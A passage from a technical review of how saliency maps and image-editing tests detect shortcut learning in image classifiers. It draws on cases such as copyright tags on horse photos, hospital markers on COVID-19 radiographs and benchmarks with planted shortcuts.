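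Cues of this kind also exist within a single hospital. A network could classify images as coming from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in an inverted colour scheme. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in another diagnosis. A network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. The evidence of a shortcut came from a test set that balanced fracture risk across patient characteristics and hospital variables such as the scanner, where the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing.

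Maps had a larger role in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The researchers built their training data as others had, combining 408 radiographs of COVID-19 patients from publications and websites with 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers made their maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many real images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

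The models lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The loss also persisted when the researchers counted only patients whose radiographs showed signs of COVID-19, according to a radiologist, so different labeling standards didn't explain it.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In the pair they describe, the swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63. For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, but judging by the reported p-value, four raised the negative image's score more, so an arbitrary patch can occasionally change the output drastically.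 Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners also raised the log odds, by 6.57.

Good performance at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, though a drop in performance there can confirm a suspected one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either correlates with the diagnosis at both the training hospital and the new one, a model can use it and still do well in the external test.

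*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports the same pattern for three published COVID-19 models. The models were more than 86% accurate on test images from COVIDx, a public collection, but did clearly worse on other data. Clinicians reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps and found that they often centred on bones and soft tissue, although COVID-19 typically shows as clouding spread across both lungs.

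COVIDx also contains shortcuts that have no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative COVIDx images by sharpness and by contrast, but could not do so in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Because this finding is about the images, it doesn't prove that any of the three COVID-19 models relied on sharpness. If one did, its Grad-CAM maps would have been unlikely to reveal it.

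### Combining many maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all twenty PASCAL VOC classes by hand before they tried a method for sorting them, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It begins with an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrinks the maps to a common size. It then measures how similar each pair of maps is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a common formula for the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

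$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and very different maps have a similarity near 0. SpRAy treats the maps as points in a network and uses their similarities as the link strengths. If the network consisted of $k$ groups with no links between them, its Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network, would have exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups have weak links between them, so the $k$ smallest eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump after them suggests $k$ groups. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

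SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, they highlighted the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that the manual inspection had missed. It was in the deep network, which had looked sound in the horse-tag comparison. This network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane images, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected its output.

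*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the results with t-SNE or UMAP, which place similar items close together on a flat chart. The 2026 reproducibility study applied SpRAy to handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and the rest white. The maps formed two clusters, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. A single map can't show whether the model used colour or shape, but someone who sees that a cluster contains only red digits can guess that the model used colour for them.

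Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups maps mainly by the position of their bright regions. If a watermark's position varies between images, its maps may end up in several clusters. The two groups for the horse tag are a mild example. Hinns and Martens instead average saliency over named parts of the image to produce Segment Attribution Tables (SATs), which avoids this problem if the segmentation model finds the watermark.

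One test of SATs used a dataset of six actions, each of which mostly appears in one setting in the training pictures, such as climbing on rock walls. One network trained only on these pictures. A second also trained on some pictures with other settings, along with cropped and flipped copies. For the three actions reported, the person had more weight in the second network's tables, and rock, water and sea generally had less. Even so, the person ranked first in only one of the six tables. The tables therefore showed the difference between the two networks, but they also suggested that the better one still relied heavily on backgrounds.

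In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training pictures carried one. Accuracy was similar on test pictures with and without watermarks until the share passed 25%. The gap then grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, at which point the network classified a picture as a zebra only if it had a watermark.

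This suggests that maps can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does, but the accuracy test was lenient. The final network classified every picture in the watermarked test set correctly, which implies that the horses in it had no watermarks. Pictures of horses with watermarks would break the correlation, and testing the network on them might have exposed the shortcut just as early.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) also reduced the work for reviewers, by having them label features inside a network. For each class, Singla and Feizi picked the most important units in the layer just before the output. Reviewers saw the five images that activated a unit most strongly, with heatmaps of where it responded, and judged whether the feature was part of the object or merely accompanied it, as fingers accompany adhesive bandages. The unit's heatmaps could then mark the same feature in many more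 images without further labelling. Singla and Feizi used these marked regions to test several popular ImageNet models and found that they relied heavily on features outside the object. The reviewers' labels record whether a feature belongs to the object, but they don't establish whether its link to the class label would break in a new setting.

### Pretrained and self-supervised models

Developers now often adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this kept their deep network from relying on the horse tag, since it had already learned from ImageNet what zebras and other horses look like. This protection is limited, because the network learned to use the blue strips during adaptation.

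A classifier can also inherit shortcuts from the pretrained network it is built on, even if its own training data are clean. One flawed network can therefore affect every classifier built on it. Many pretrained networks are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without class labels. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, used attribution methods adapted to such networks and found widespread Clever Hans effects. Classifiers built on these networks performed much worse when the mix of images changed.

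*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised and self-supervised versions of the same architecture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The model in this study makes 196 tokens from an image 224 pixels wide. It can also process fewer tokens, so a researcher can delete a patch without painting anything over it. As with occlusion, a token's influence is how much the model's confidence in the correct label drops when the token is deleted.

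Kang and colleagues then compared the tokens outside a box around the object with those inside it. One measure divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside, and another does the same with the averages. They interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. Their three models were an ordinary supervised one; DINO, which learns to produce matching outputs for different views of an image; and MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. These are the mean ratios on ImageNet, without the images in which the box filled almost the whole frame:

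| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest influence, images all three models got right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Largest influence, images at least one got wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average influence, images all three models got right | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average influence, images at least one got wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO had the lowest ratios throughout, so training without labels does not by itself make a model depend more on the background. MAE had the highest ratios on the images that all three models classified correctly. Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on spurious features when they classify an image correctly. The ratios of the largest influences fit this conclusion, but the averages suggest the opposite for the supervised model and MAE.

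Object size also complicates the comparison. The largest ratios came from images in which the box covered at most 40 tokens. If the box covers ten tokens, 186 lie outside it, and the largest of 186 noisy numbers will usually exceed the largest of ten even if the background is irrelevant. Some high scores can also be explained by legitimate evidence outside the box. "Space bar" was among the worst classes for all three models, but its box contains only the bar, and the surrounding keys are good evidence of what it is.

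The method found watermarks that influenced predictions. It is less suited to a large, uniform background because, like occlusion with small squares, it removes only one patch at a time. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their scores against known shortcuts.

### Testing a suspicion by editing the image

Once a map or a table has suggested a shortcut, a reviewer can change the suspected feature and run the model again. The simplest edit is to remove an object. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) does this systematically with a method called SPIRE, which uses images in which every object has been outlined by hand. Hiding the people in pictures of tennis rackets changed one model's prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. SPIRE then adds edited images to the training data so that seeing a person no longer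 helps the model predict a racket. The retrained models were more accurate on images where the shortcut doesn't help.

Adding noise is a less drastic edit. It obscures details but leaves the layout of the picture alone. Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. They added noise to either the object or the background and measured the accuracy each time. If $a_f$ is the accuracy with a noisy foreground, $a_b$ the accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar a$ their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity is

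$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_b - a_f}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

A model with 90% accuracy under background noise and 60% under foreground noise has a mean accuracy of 0.75 and an RFS of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean, which makes it easier to compare models with different overall robustness to noise. A negative RFS means that background noise reduces accuracy more than foreground noise does.

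Moayeri and colleagues found that ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, had lower relative foreground sensitivity after adversarial training. This was surprising because developers use adversarial training to make models more robust, by teaching them to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Both ResNets and transformers also had lower values after contrastive training, a self-supervised method that pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. DINO's good results in the study by Kang and colleagues therefore don't extend to self-supervised models in general.

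Every edit also produces an image unlike those the model was trained on. Kang and colleagues masked parts of photographs and gave them to a ResNet, which labelled a panda as a soccer ball, a corgi as a doormat, and a brambling (a small bird) as a crossword puzzle. Their vision transformers recognised all three animals when the researchers deleted the masked tokens instead. What remained of each image was evidently enough to identify the animal, so the masks themselves had caused the ResNet's errors. A reviewer who masked the background and saw the panda's label change might wrongly attribute the change to the missing background.

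### An audit of 100 cow pictures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cow classifier's saliency maps highlight grass and a reviewer wants to test the classifier. She takes 100 photographs of cows on pasture, cuts out each cow and pastes it onto a beach. The classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 61%. She also pastes the same cows onto other pastures to measure how much the editing itself lowers accuracy. Finally, she runs the classifier on the original pastures with the cows removed and the gaps filled in.

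| Version of the 100 pictures | Labelled "cow" |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 94 |
| Cow pasted onto another pasture | 85 |
| Cow pasted onto a beach | 61 |
| Pasture without the cow | 30 |

The better estimate of the drop caused by the change of scenery is 24 percentage points, the difference between the two pasted versions. The first comparison suggests a drop of 33 points for the beach, but moving a cow from one pasture to another already causes a drop of nine, perhaps because the edges look unnatural or the light comes from the wrong side.

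With only 100 pictures, this figure is uncertain. Say the classifier recognised 28 cows only on the new pasture and four only on the beach. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{28 + 4 - \tfrac{24^2}{100}} \approx 5.1$$

percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 34. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the background matters to this classifier, but not exactly how much.

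The pictures without cows test whether a pasture alone is enough for the label, which the swap can't show. The classifier labels 30 of them as cows. Some of these errors could again come from the editing, since a badly filled gap can keep the outline or shadow of a cow. The reviewer could check this by filling a gap of the same shape in photographs of empty fields, or by using such photographs unedited.

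Editing artefacts can also hide a shortcut. If the cut-out includes a fringe of grass around the hooves, the classifier may still label the beach image "cow" because of that grass. Pasting the same cut-out onto a pasture doesn't correct for this, because the fringe is present in both versions. Real photographs of cows on beaches would avoid both kinds of error, if the reviewer had enough of them.

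The 24-point drop measures how much the classifier depends on the background in these pictures. The loss of accuracy in use depends on how often such backgrounds appear. If 5% of the cows it classifies are on beaches, overall accuracy falls by just over one percentage point, but someone who uses it only on the coast would see the full drop.

### Reported finds and unreported misses

The horse tag and the blue strips show that maps can reveal shortcuts that people had not suspected. With the COVID-19 models, maps highlighted specific markers that the researchers could then swap. In the pneumonia study, the evidence against the network comes from differences between hospitals and from the training sets with altered rates of disease, and it would be almost as strong without any maps.

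The published cases don't show how often a review of saliency maps finds a shortcut that is there. Ten reported shortcuts could have come from reviews of eleven models with shortcuts or of a thousand, because shortcuts that nobody notices go unreported. False alarms are probably missing from the record too, since a reviewer who suspects a bright background, swaps it and sees no change has little to publish. The published cases also over-represent shortcuts that are easy to see and edit, such as a tag, compared with those without a location, such as a difference in sharpness.

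The blue strips are a rare documented case of reviewers missing a shortcut when they examined saliency maps, and it came to light only because the same team later used a better method. Several of its members had helped invent LRP, and they had examined maps for every class. A less practised reviewer with a handful of maps would presumably miss more, but one case is not enough to estimate how often reviewers miss shortcuts. To measure that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know in advance.

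## Tests on classifiers with a planted shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut by adding a mark, such as a text tag, to every training image of one class before training a classifier. They also train a second classifier on the same images without the mark. Because they know which classifier uses the mark, they can compare the saliency maps of both, on images with and without it, to see whether the maps would have revealed the shortcut.

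### Random weights and random labels

In an earlier, simpler test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used networks that had learned nothing useful. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input, and checked whether its maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned how images relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained one.

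Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both checks. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, however many layers had random weights. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU unit, and its maps closely resemble an edge detector's output. For Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. A reviewer whose heatmap shows only the size of the scores could miss this change.

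The result for Guided Backpropagation depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed these checks. With only one object in the picture, a method that traces edges will probably highlight that object whatever the network has learned. Passing the two-object check shows that a method's maps depend on what the network learned, which is necessary for finding a shortcut but far from sufficient.

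### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut in the background by placing every bird in their training set on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. The researchers then compared the maps from fifteen attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the score to the background. They measured how alike the maps looked with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images.

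Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. In a second comparison, the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's map of the background without the animal. Every method then scored at least 0.78, and one of the SmoothGrad variants scored highest, at 0.98. This comparison is more lenient because it mostly tests whether a map resembles the one for the empty background, but the researchers took both comparisons as evidence that the maps identify the background.

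Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to the ideal map. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone or both. The 97% figure shows that the network can classify images from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animal. A map that highlights the dog could therefore be correct, as it could for a model that responds to whichever signal is stronger.

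### Making the shortcut necessary

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the original image useless for predicting the label. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are as random as coin tosses. The researchers then plant the feature in every image with one of the new labels, so only a classifier that uses the feature can reliably exceed 50% accuracy. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by chance is about $10^{-44}$.

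A classifier can also use the absence of a mark. Suppose that one class has a watermark at the top of each image and the other has one at the bottom. A classifier could look only at the top edge and treat an empty edge as evidence for the second class, so a map that highlights the empty edge would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a mark could appear as part of the correct region $F$. They measure the share of the total score $s$ that falls there:

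$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy percent of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all the score in their saliency maps should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the score in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random placement.

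A reviewer can still notice a shortcut when the planted region's share of the total score is well below 100%. On SHAP's averages, a pixel inside the region had about three times the score of a pixel outside it. If a watermark covered 5% of the image and received half the total score, its pixels would average 19 times the score of the others, and it would be hard to miss. The same share is much harder to notice when the planted feature covers a large area.

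### Measurements with a hospital tag

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps can reveal a shortcut the reviewer doesn't already suspect. They used hand radiographs sorted into five stages of bone age, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of each dataset. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

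They first checked that each classifier $f$ really used the planted feature. If $x_c$ is the image $x$ with the feature added and $j$ is the class that had it in training, the spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x_c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Suppose a classifier puts 200 untagged radiographs in classes other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them change to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag. Its spurious score is 180/200, or 0.9. The researchers called a classifier a spurious model if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. A classifier with a score of 0.4 would belong to neither group.

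They then used SSIM for four comparisons:

- The measure for known shortcuts compares the spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the map shows the shortcut.
- The measure for unknown shortcuts compares the two models' maps of an untagged image. If it is high, the spurious model's map gives a reviewer no reason for concern.
- The false alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. If it is high, the normal model appears to use the tag as well.
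- A variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map.

Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are their results for the tag:

| Images and method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm | Normal model vs. ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
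| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradients | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradients | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
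| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

In the first column, the maps of spurious models resemble the ideal map at least moderately in most cases, but the maps of normal models resemble it almost as much. The largest difference between the first and last columns is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on bone age. For gradients on dogs, the normal model's map is closer to the ideal than the spurious model's map is. A reviewer who sees a bright tag therefore learns little about which kind of model produced the map.

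The figures for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a shortcut when the reviewer has only untagged images. Yet by their own scale, most of the values indicate only weak similarity between the two models' maps, so the maps do differ. The conclusion is still plausible, because the difference helps only a reviewer who has a normal model for comparison. Even then, two normal models trained from different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and a value of 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar those maps are.

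Zhou and colleagues note that a reviewer who already suspects the tag hardly needs a saliency map, because editing the images tests the suspicion directly. The spurious score uses such edits to measure how often the tag changes the label, which a map can't show.

### False alarms

A normal model's map can highlight the tag because of how the method computes scores. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives dark pixels scores close to zero, and the corners of a radiograph are usually almost black. The pixels of a white tag in a corner differ from the baseline as much as possible, so even a small gradient gives the tag a noticeable score.

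In an invented example, a linear model has a weight of 0.02 on a pixel in the hand, where the brightness is 0.4, and a leftover weight of 0.01 on a pixel in the corner. Each pixel's score in the map is its weight times its brightness, so the hand pixel scores 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The corner pixel scores 0 without the tag, but 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 with a white tag. The tag is therefore brighter in the map than the hand, although its weight is half as large.

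Guided Backpropagation produces false alarms for a different reason. It tends to trace edges, and a tag consists of sharp edges, so it tends to highlight tags whether or not they matter to the classifier. This fits the table, where it has the highest value in the first column for every dataset and the highest in both false alarm columns.

A reviewer can raise a false alarm even when the map is correct. A spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely moves an image into one particular class, but the tag can still affect the output. If adding the tag lowers the score of the winning class from 8 to 7.5 while the next class has a score of 5, the label stays the same, but a faithful map should still give the tag some importance. Software often makes such a small effect look large by scaling each heatmap to its own brightest pixel.

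Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, also found that some methods are more prone to false positives than others. The benchmark doesn't need an ideal map because it compares pairs of models in which one is known to rely more on a feature than the other. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this is always known, since a model that classifies backgrounds can ignore an object even if the object also predicts the label.

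### Blurred backgrounds

The maps failed to reveal a blurred-background shortcut even when the researchers knew what to look for. The measure for known shortcuts ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The false alarm measure ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, so the normal and spurious models' maps were often more similar to each other than the spurious model's map was to the ideal one.

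This is to be expected, since the maps of a model that uses sharpness tend to trace edges, including the object's outline. The ideal map for this test highlights the whole blurred background instead.

The exact size of the failure on bone age is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent figures for how closely the blur model's maps match the ground truth. The main results give 0.13 to 0.21, but another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92. For the tag, the two sets of figures are much closer. The main text clearly follows the lower bone-age figures, and Adebayo and colleagues say their findings agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, who also found the methods ineffective for features that aren't visible.

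Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but like the maps it detected blur poorly. The paper also includes a study with human reviewers, but these measurements don't depend on it.

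### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain more information about shortcuts than SSIM can detect. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier, which receives a map and predicts whether the model that produced it uses a shortcut. The score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from models it wasn't trained on, so 50% means it did no better than guessing.

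The idea comes from information theory. If half the maps come from each kind of model, the lowest possible average loss of the second classifier, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same distribution of maps, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Cardozo and colleagues found the loss difficult to estimate with real classifiers, so they report accuracy instead.

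For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. They used the maps of 70 models of each kind to train the second classifier and kept the remaining 60 models for testing. The images came from dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a collection of rendered solid ones. The planted features were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. With maps from Integrated Gradients, the second classifier had these accuracies:

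| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unmarked images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unmarked images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The most surprising results are for images that don't contain the planted feature and don't belong to the class that had it in training. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes maps of these images that would alert a person, but the second classifier was almost always right. Training on a shortcut evidently changes a network's maps in ways not obviously connected to the shortcut.

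Cardozo and colleagues also tested the SSIM measures on two sets of artificial maps: ideal maps, which highlighted the planted stripe whenever they should, and maps of random noise. The measure for unknown shortcuts was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Cardozo and colleagues' own score was 82.3% for the ideal maps and 51.2% for the random ones.

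This criticism is serious, but the figure of 0.996 may depend on how the maps were scaled. SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero. For two unrelated noise maps with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is approximately

$$\frac{C}{2\sigma^2 + C}.$$

If map values range from 0 to 1, $C$ is usually 0.0009. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 then gives an SSIM of about 0.01, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 gives 0.95. Two faint maps can therefore score high whatever they contain. Adebayo and colleagues report that random images scored far below 0.1 in their calibration, and their results vary widely between methods, so their figures are probably less affected. The noise test still shows that SSIM values from different studies aren't comparable.

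A more important limitation is that the second classifier learned from 140 models already known to be spurious or normal. Cardozo and colleagues trained it separately for each planted feature, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed to it on the map. No reviewer has 70 spurious and 70 normal versions of the model under review. Anyone who could train the normal versions would already know how to remove the shortcut and could use one of them instead.

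The experiment shows that the maps contain the information, but it does not show that a reviewer can extract it. If software could extract it, combining several maps of a model might give higher accuracy than using one. At 80% accuracy per map, a majority vote over eleven maps would be right 99% of the time if the errors were independent. Errors on maps of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

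Some newer methods also look for patterns over many maps but need fewer models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their scores over the dataset, and compares the rankings of three models, using a permutation test to estimate whether the differences could be due to chance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects that pooling maps over a dataset assumes that a shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. It instead groups maps with similar spatial patterns, so it can show several shortcuts separately.

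### Looking in the training images

An ordinary saliency map can't highlight a planted feature in an image that lacks it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore make maps of the training images. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, left the pictures of cows unchanged, and trained a network to distinguish the two. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such error mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause of the error.

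Their method first finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a training image and a test image, it computes how each would change the network's weights $\theta$ if the network learned from it for one more step. The similarity of the two images is the cosine of the angle between these changes:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big).$$

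The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image then shows which part of that image matters for the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

Bacha and George checked the method on small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels and trained the network on the result for one step. This lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The maps therefore find training pixels that affect a prediction. The sheep experiment is weaker evidence for reviewers, because it starts from a misclassified picture of a sheep without a square. Someone who has such a picture already has a case that breaks the correlation and knows that something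 is wrong. The method can then help explain the error if the training images are available.

A small demonstration in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, gives a different result for Grad-CAM on unmarked images. It uses a network that distinguishes cats from cars in CIFAR-10. One version trained on cars with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner, and the other trained on the same pictures without it. For each map, the test was whether the brightest point fell inside the square's position:

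| Model and test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks there | Grad-CAM map peaks there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, marked images | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut model, marked images | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut model, unmarked images | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The square's position covers about 2.4% of the image, so chance can't explain these rates. Birchfield attributes the difference between the two methods to Grad-CAM's averaging, which smooths out noise, but this doesn't explain why an empty corner should be bright at all. A more likely explanation, which Zhou and colleagues give as their reason for counting empty regions, is that the network learned to check the corner and treat a missing square as evidence for a cat. The sheep network could have done the same, but Bacha and George show only one Grad-CAM map, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

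The normal model's maps never peaked on the square, whereas Adebayo and colleagues measured false alarms in 2022. These results can be consistent because SSIM compares whole maps, and a tag can be bright in a map without being its brightest point. A reviewer who worries only about the brightest point will probably raise fewer false alarms than one who worries about any highlighted tag, but could also miss a shortcut when the map highlights other features too. The demonstration can't show how much this matters, because it covers one tiny network with one conspicuous mark.

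### From planted to natural shortcuts

Most planted shortcuts are easier to find than natural ones. Experimenters usually put the same tag in the same place on every image of one class, so the tag predicts the label perfectly. The hospital cues that Zech and colleagues found were spread over most of the radiograph, so nobody could draw the ideal map that the tests require. The good results for tags and squares are therefore weak evidence that maps would reveal a shortcut that affects the whole image, and the results for blur suggest that maps would do much worse on such a shortcut.

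The choice of models also makes the task easier, because the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 select classifiers that either depend on the planted feature almost completely or barely react to it. A classifier may use a natural shortcut only in difficult cases and rely on legitimate features for the rest. He and colleagues cover the stages in between by following a network as it gradually learns a planted trigger, but their trigger also has a definite location. Integrated Gradients was among the methods that did well in these tests, although the usual deletion tests had rated every method poorly on complex data. He and colleagues also found that a method's settings strongly affect how faithful its maps are, and they warn that people sometimes choose settings because the maps look sensible.

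The planted tests may overstate how often false alarms occur in practice. A normal model trained on images without the tag has had no chance to learn that the tag is irrelevant. In a real hospital, tags might appear on images of every class, and a network trained on those images could learn to ignore them. Its maps might then highlight tags less often than the normal models' maps did in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues.

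The usefulness of a warning also depends on how common shortcuts are. Planted tests can't measure this, because the experimenters decide how many models have a shortcut. Suppose a reviewer using saliency maps flags 80% of models with a shortcut and 20% of models without one. If half of all models have a shortcut, as in the test by Cardozo and colleagues, 80% of the flagged models have one. If only one model in ten has a shortcut, this falls to 31%, and most of the models the reviewer rejects would be sound.

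## Whether a map centred on the object predicts performance in new settings

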